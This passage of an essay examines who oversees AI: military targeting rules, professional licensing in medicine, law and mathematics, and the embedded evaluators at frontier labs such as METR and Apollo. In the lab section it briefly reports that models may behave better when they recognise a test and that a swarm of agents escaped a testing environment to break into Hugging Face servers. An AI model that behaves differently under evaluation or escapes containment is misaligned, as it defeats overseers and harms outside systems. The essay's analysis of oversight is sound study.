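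The directive's wording is weak because nobody has defined "appropriate". Hawley saw the same problem with an older legal requirement for "positive human control" over missile defences. Developers and commanders were confident that they met it, even if they did little more than have someone sit at the console. On paper, the crews who shot down the Tornado and the F-18 had the opportunity to exercise judgement. The directive's requirement for realistic testing may do more to prevent such accidents than its best-known phrase, if the tests include the crews.

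On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A Small Wars Journal article said the revision might relax the requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited operators' use of their own judgement, a reasonable concern given the friendly aircraft lost in 2003.

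Five days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though it encourages the military to make full use of autonomous weapons in general.

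The draft would also set up a central record of failures and near misses. Aviation's experience suggests that this could be valuable, but that crews report their own errors more readily when they have some protection from punishment. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check that the weapons work as expected. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill still does not explain what human judgement would look like in practice.

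A binding international definition seems unlikely soon. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported in November that both countries looked set to resist treaty negotiations. America's allies use their own formulas. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three such formulas among Australia's coalition partners, so officers in the same operation may be working to different standards.

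### Who supervises AI targeting tools

The directive covers only weapons, so it appears to leave out software that only recommends targets. This gap matters because AI has spread fastest in target recommendation. The Senate's draft would partly close the gap by also requiring human judgement when the military uses AI to plan attacks.

The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help find targets. Before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information within minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time.

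Army targeting staffs come mainly from intelligence and field artillery, with military lawyers to advise them. Flying experience is not a special qualification for targeting work, in contrast to the Air Force's armed drones, whose pilots must be officers. The staff check what the software proposes, and a commander, often a senior one, approves the strike. A senior commander is usually further from the raw data than the staff and relies on them to have caught the software's mistakes.

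The smaller staff may be the greater risk. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each has about a hundredth of the time per target, unless the software also does most of the checking. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI could select targets faster than people can verify them. Adding a more senior officer to approve the list would not solve that problem.

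Human oversight of AI targeting depends on earlier decisions as well as on the time an operator spends on each target. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that those reports are probably wrong and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human judgement was the decision about how certain the software had to be, which somebody made before any operator saw a name.

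The Pentagon is now deciding who will make a career of this work. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots from all the services. An officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, will lead it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule under which the services were to receive instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December. The command should start work by October 2027.

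Such a career path could speed adoption, as Rosen's research suggests, and could also improve oversight. Patriot crews rotated out of their jobs before mastering them, whereas a separate career field could keep operators with one system long enough to learn how it fails. Better oversight would depend on whether the services reward people for stopping a machine as well as for using it.

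## How doctors, lawyers and other professions claim the oversight of AI

Doctors, lawyers and therapists get their authority from a licence, whereas an officer's authority over a weapon comes from rank and orders. The licence allows them to do certain work, and the state can punish anyone who does that work without one. When AI can do part of the work, the licence gives them a strong claim to supervise the AI, and lawmakers have mostly accepted that claim.

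### Laws that keep the decision with a licensed person

A law Illinois passed in August 2025 is one of the clearest examples of a profession claiming oversight of AI. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, note-keeping and similar support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The therapist keeps "full responsibility" for its output, and violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Illinois was the second state to ban AI-delivered psychotherapy, after Nevada, according to *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*.

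IDFPR, the state department that licenses therapists, presented the law mainly as a protection for patients in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). But the official statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), also mentions "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers, an aim lawmakers rarely state so openly.

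Chatbots can endanger patients, and several families have sued chatbot makers after suicides. But the Act provides no way for even a good chatbot to be approved for therapeutic conversation. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Dartmouth College researchers gave half of them a chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. After a month, users with depression reported about half as many symptoms as before, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. An Illinois clinic could not offer Therabot as therapy even if a psychologist read every message, because the Act's ban on therapeutic conversation by chatbots has no exception for supervised use.

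The Act also exempts clergy, peer supporters and self-help material, so people without a licence may still counsel someone in distress if they don't present it as therapy. It probably doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots that aren't marketed as therapy either, though many people confide in them. The Act therefore protects therapists' professional territory more reliably than it protects chatbot users.

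Other laws reserve a narrower decision for professionals. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using software alone to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The state's medical association sponsored the bill. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that stops companies from calling software a nurse, but it does not restrict which nursing tasks software can do.

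Lawyers hardly needed new legislation to claim oversight of AI. American states already bar unlicensed people from practising law, and professional rules make lawyers responsible for their assistants' work. In 2024 the American Bar Association applied those rules to generative AI. It told lawyers to understand the tools they use, protect clients' secrets, and check the output as thoroughly as the task requires. It also told lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they spend, which works against its members' incomes because they cannot bill for the hours that AI saves.

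The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require overseers to hold a professional licence, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained technician if national medical law allowed it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

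Contracts and insurance strengthen the professions' claim to oversee AI. The roughly 15,000 New York nurses who went on strike in January 2026 included limits on AI among their demands. A malpractice policy usually covers the errors of a practitioner or a hospital's staff, so a hospital that let software decide alone would have to settle who pays for the software's mistakes. A few companies have taken on that risk, including Digital Diagnostics, which sells a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images and carries its own malpractice insurance.

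### How well licensed people check

Requiring a doctor to make a decision does not guarantee that the doctor will consider it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had selected the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and described the program as a simple sorting tool. If the report is right, licensed people were already making the decisions at Cigna, as California's law now requires. A more useful part of that law says that insurers' software must take each patient's medical history into account.

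Lawyers' failures to check AI output are easier to see than doctors'. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI but held that they must ensure their filings are accurate. By the end of 2025, a public list kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin included several hundred filings with invented material. Courts catch these errors partly because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up the citations. Hospitals have no such opponent, so a doctor's careless approval of AI output may go unnoticed.

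Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) observed radiologists using AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age in three departments of a large American hospital. The software's results often differed from a radiologist's first opinion and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final judgement. They had developed ways of examining the results, comparing what they knew with what the software might be responding to. Radiologists in the other two departments formally had an AI assistant but did not let it affect their decisions. The hospital had bought the same kind of help for all three, so the benefit depended heavily on working habits.

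Professionals can fail at oversight by accepting the software's mistakes as well as by ignoring it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced about 46 per cent. The groups were small, and the researchers made the advice wrong more often than a good product would be, which should have made it easier to distrust.

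Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found nearly the reverse in an experiment on chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although they and the AI were reading the same image and tended to make the same mistakes. On average, the AI's help did not improve their diagnoses. The economists concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these habits, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

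Doctors have also struggled to benefit from chatbots. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Those with the chatbot scored 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 on its own scored about 92 per cent. The doctors may have gained so little because nobody had trained them to use the chatbot.

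### What a less accurate doctor can add

The gap in accuracy is now large on some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of the MAI-DxO system, which was published in Science in October. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of medical experts who decide together what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their theories as results come in.

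The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a simulation. In the earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the doctors had no textbooks or search engines and scored about 20 per cent. Critics considered that unfair, so the published study also tested doctors with reference materials. EconoTimes reports the results in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

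| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. References helped the doctors considerably but closed less than a quarter of the gap on the hard cases. However, the doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would send a baffling case to specialists. The simulation also supplied the findings on request and could not show whether patients would have done better.

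If those figures held in a hospital, the value of having a doctor check the AI would depend on when the doctor overruled it. Suppose both see 100 very hard cases, and the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. If the doctor's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the doctor would know the right answer in about 6 of the 17 cases the AI missed (36 per cent of 17), but would be wrong in about 53 of the 83 cases the AI got right.

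| What the doctor does | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's diagnosis | 83 |
| Always substitutes their own | 36 |
| Corrects 5 of the AI's errors and spoils 2 of its correct answers | 86 |
| Corrects 5 of the AI's errors and spoils 10 of its correct answers | 78 |

A doctor who corrects five of the AI's errors does more good than harm only if they spoil fewer than five of its 83 correct answers, or about 6 per cent. Someone much less accurate than the AI can do this, just as a proofreader can find mistakes in a book they could not have written. But it requires the doctor to intervene because of something specific, such as a test result from the wrong patient, and not simply because they would have given a different diagnosis. Agarwal's findings suggest that the estimate of six catchable errors is probably too high for puzzles that are hard for everyone.

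A doctor who doubts the AI can order another test or ask a specialist instead of overruling it. A false alarm then wastes time and money but does not overturn a correct diagnosis. If doctors did this every time they disagreed with the AI, however, more than half of these cases would go to a specialist.

Doctors may be most useful where the software is weakest. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, which found that language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives a doctor should consider. A good list matters most before the decisive test. Doctors can also examine the patient, notice that the history is unreliable, and find out which treatment the patient would accept. Microsoft's simulation tested little of this, but the company plans a study at a Boston hospital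 in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them separately.

The best evidence that people and AI can share medical work safely comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to sort the scans, so that usually only one radiologist read those with a low risk score. Radiologists still decided which women to call back. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual method. Using AI to direct radiologists' attention to the riskiest scans is probably a better use of their limited time than having them approve every result.

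Professionals who oversee AI must also stay competent to check its work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They report that the share of colonoscopies done without AI that found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent after AI was introduced. The study did not use random assignment, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a profession could keep the legal right to oversee AI while gradually losing the skill to do so.

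### Why professionals may hide their use of AI

Professionals also judge one another's skill, which influences how they use AI. For *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one description each, out of three, of a doctor treating a patient with diabetes, and asked them to rate the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The doctor scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when using AI to verify a decision already made, and 3.79 when using it as the main tool. The clinicians still considered AI useful for making assessments accurate.

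Some of that penalty may be reasonable, because a doctor who let a chatbot lead in August and September 2024, when the survey ran, may have been careless. But the doctor who used AI to verify a decision also lost almost a full point, although checking with a second source should make a decision safer. The survey's response rate was also low, at about 7 per cent of the mailing list.

Experiments that hold the quality of the work constant weaken incompetence as an explanation. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had software engineers review the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed the programmer had used AI rated that person's competence 9 per cent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

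*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found the effect outside the professions as well. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments, which involved more than 4,400 people. Participants rated workers who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than workers who had help from a colleague or no help. The penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI, and frequent AI users were less likely to think badly of others who used it. The penalty may therefore fade as AI becomes ordinary, much as pilots stopped regarding instruments as a crutch.

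Patients judge doctors in a similar way, though less severely. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 American adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 out of 5 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.71 when the doctor used it for administration, and 3.66 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, the effect was stronger among younger people, so older patients' distrust of new technology can't alone explain it.

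These penalties give professionals a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, people who imagined using AI at work said they would be less willing to tell others about it than people who imagined using an ordinary tool. A doctor might paste a case into a chatbot on a private phone and record the answer as their own opinion. A supervisor would then have no reason to look for the errors that chatbots typically make, and the hospital could not trace several similar mistakes to one faulty product. A doctor might also tell colleagues that they had only used AI to check a decision, when the AI had suggested it.

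It is unclear how often professionals hide their AI use. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that about three-quarters of American office workers are open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. That figure may be unreliable, because Atlassian sells workplace software and people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in surveys. Even if the figure is right, a hospital where the remaining quarter of staff hid their AI use would have a serious problem. Researchers could measure hidden use by comparing hospital network records with the AI use that staff declare, although this would miss use on private phones. Aviation's experience suggests that a hospital would learn more by promising not to punish people who report mistakes they made with AI.

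The penalty may reduce automation bias by giving doctors who want their colleagues' respect a reason to form an opinion before consulting the AI. This benefit is lost if they only pretend to have done so.

### Mathematicians and the purpose of a proof

Mathematicians have no licence to protect them. Anyone may publish a proof, and a company can announce one without a mathematician's permission. Mathematicians' response to AI therefore shows how a profession defends its role with little except reputation and shared standards.

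In June 2026 Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It says that credit and responsibility for a result belong to people and that authors should disclose the AI tools they used. It urges professional societies to insist on publication in peer-reviewed journals, since a press release cannot replace review. It also suggests that protecting mathematicians' values may be worth getting results later, an unusually open acceptance of slower adoption. One count on the declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names.

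In September 2026, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that it appeared a week after AI had settled one of the field's biggest open problems. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They object that a solution is only a means to understanding, and that companies announce solutions too fast for anyone to explain the methods or credit earlier work. They also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems.

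The emphasis changed between June and September. The first threat listed in the Leiden Declaration was that AI produces convincing but unreliable proofs, while the medallists hardly mention errors. Mathematicians did not invent their concern for understanding in response to AI, however. The Leiden text also valued it, and the Fields medallist William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, not theorems. The belief is still convenient for mathematicians because it keeps them necessary, and a sceptic could say that they made it their objection only once AI had overcome the old one.

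Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that some human proofs are already too much for one person to absorb, and that communities of mathematicians learned to interpret them. His employer has an interest in the question, as do the medallists. The demand for credit also faces a practical problem. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman notes that mathematicians normally cite only the results they use directly, so human work will become harder to see as AI-written proofs build on one another.

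The most important change for oversight is that computers can check a formal proof line by line. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, which is a smaller job but requires expertise. The Leiden Declaration makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of any argument they publish, including the parts a machine produced. An author who cannot fully follow such an argument would be accepting blame for something they do not control.

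### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that position a "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, a person who had only limited control over it absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of the Air France A330 that crashed in 2009. The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand is arguably another example.

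Uber's test car in Arizona is a harder case. In March 2018 the car, driving itself, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Nearly all the legal blame fell on the person who was easiest to identify, though she was not blameless. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that such a monotonous job produces.

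Professional oversight can put people in the same position. The Illinois Act makes therapists fully responsible for software they did not write and cannot inspect. It limits the risk by keeping AI away from clients, but a therapist could still be blamed for an error hidden in an automated summary. A doctor with 20 seconds to approve each result would be in a worse position, because they would not have time to find the mistakes they have the authority to stop.

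Blame also affects how professionals check AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 73 per cent when an AI had detected the haemorrhage and the radiologist had disagreed, and about 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a legal reason to agree with the software, even when their own judgement is better. The threat of liability, which should make people check carefully, may therefore encourage automation bias.

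One remedy is to make each party responsible for what it controls. The American Medical Association argues that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures, as Digital Diagnostics has done. This would benefit doctors, but it would also give developers a reason to fix faults that only they can fix. A hospital that sets a pace of work too fast for anyone to check the AI's output should share the liability.

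### Protecting patients and protecting incomes

The main justification for licensing is that patients and clients usually cannot judge expert work, even afterwards. A licence gives them some assurance of training, and a regulator can take it away from a person who abuses it. Professionals also owe duties to their clients that a software company may not. When an insurer profits from refusing treatment, a doctor with a reputation and a licence to lose may resist, while the insurer's software will not. The Cigna case suggests that this protection works only if the doctor has time and some independence from the employer.

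Licensing also raises pay. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar unlicensed workers, although unmeasured differences in ability may explain some of the gap. The benefit of licensing to patient care is less certain.

The closest evidence concerns nurse practitioners, highly trained nurses who in some American states may work only under a doctor's supervision. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared states as they changed these rules. Where nurse practitioners could do more without a doctor, the price of a child's routine check-up fell by between 3 and 16 per cent, and the researchers found no change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Supervision appears to have cost patients money without measurably improving safety. However, those outcomes are crude measures of the quality of a check-up, and nurse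 practitioners are trained people with their own licences. The study gives reason to ask for evidence that supervision helps, but it does not show that AI can safely work without it.

A regulator could get that evidence by inserting known errors into a sample of AI results and counting how many the licensed checkers catch, how many correct results they wrongly change, and whether trained people without the licence do as well. Reserving the checking for doctors would protect patients if doctors did clearly better, but it would mostly protect doctors if others matched them.

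Illinois could test its two stated aims in a similar way. It could allow a chatbot to treat mild depression after it passed a trial, with a licensed therapist paid to monitor it. Therapists who objected mainly to unsafe products should be able to accept that. Opposition to any chatbot, however well it performed, would suggest that therapists cared more about jobs or professional identity than about safety.

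## Who oversees the companies that build advanced AI

No government licenses the people who check whether an advanced AI model is dangerous. Nobody can bar a careless AI auditor from practising, as a medical board can a doctor, and auditors have not agreed on what a competent one must know. Few AI safety researchers belong to a union, and they depend on the companies for unreleased models to study, which only the companies can provide, and in many cases for a job. AI auditors also lack the legally recognised claim to their work that pilots and doctors can defend, and must ask the companies they assess for access.

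### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly just before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late. A company may already be using a dangerous model internally by then, and the risk often depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check on the finished model would have come too late to prevent that. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was seeking work as an embedded evaluator, but the reasoning is sound.

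Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

### Who can publish, redact or delay

In October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

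| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

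METR is also allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Apollo negotiated a similar right at OpenAI, which it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The companies give up little secrecy by allowing these disclosures, and readers can see how far they are relying on the assessor's word.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI accepted them voluntarily. He also notes that the company presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

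Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anthropic and OpenAI already have assessors, so the hiring deadline may change more at the other four.

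The companies choose their own auditors, which is a more serious weakness than the missing date. Anthropic believes evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients adopt Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Accenture may do honest work, but it would lose business if its findings deterred customers.

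An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show which mattered most. The six AI companies could still adopt all the changes together by paying into a fund and letting someone else assign the auditors and recheck some of their work.

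Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Those regulators can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its criticism. In Abbott's terms, embedded assessors have an advisory jurisdiction, the weakest kind. Legal power would not guarantee strict oversight, however. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks.

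### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence from elsewhere supported it.

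Anthropic and METR next disagreed about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers, and Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for it. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made this work much faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a less certain private version, which gave a central speedup estimate of just under two times but said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

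In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

METR's measurements cannot settle whether the figure was above or below two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), again with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's public statement was therefore not clearly false, but it left out a doubt that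 the company had recorded privately. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The episode shows that METR can publicly contradict its host on a sensitive subject, but it is less reassuring about whether anyone else can check METR's findings. According to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had mentioned far less redaction in its spring report. The pace of a company's progress is closely tied to its trade secrets, so the public may get the least evidence on this subject, however independent the assessor is.

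Critics also doubt METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the autumn assessment. METR took no payment for it but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Gyges wrote in September, before METR contradicted Anthropic over the August report. That contradiction is evidence that METR can be a meaningful check, although Anthropic can still withdraw its access.

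### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look and what the records mean. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details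 from material before sharing it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about secrets while doing honest safety work. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people who handled information the same way for commercial reasons. If it has not, the researchers' account becomes more likely.

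Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who does not know exactly what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an assessor are safe. Airlines reduced this problem by stating in advance which reported errors they would not punish. OpenAI could similarly promise not to dismiss anyone for answering an assessor's questions in good faith.

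### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve much of the design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported directly to the agency. In 2009 Boeing took over choosing and managing them, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

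The scheme has advantages, because the engineers who work on an aircraft know it better than a regulator could. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee's inquiry, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing employee with FAA authority had asked colleagues in 2016 about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, the main problems in both crashes. Boeing did not change the design enough. The employee had the right expertise and asked the right questions, but did not tell the FAA.

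The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role. Of the respondents, 39 per cent had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision, but Boeing conducted it, so the company's critics cannot have slanted the questions.

The FAA was also at fault. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, so moving the work to government employees would not have fully solved the problem. A separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and should continue.

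Congress kept the FAA's delegation scheme but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves each new member, and members may speak to the agency directly. Managers who interfere with members' work break the law. Congress also gave manufacturers' employees the whistleblower protection that airline employees already had.

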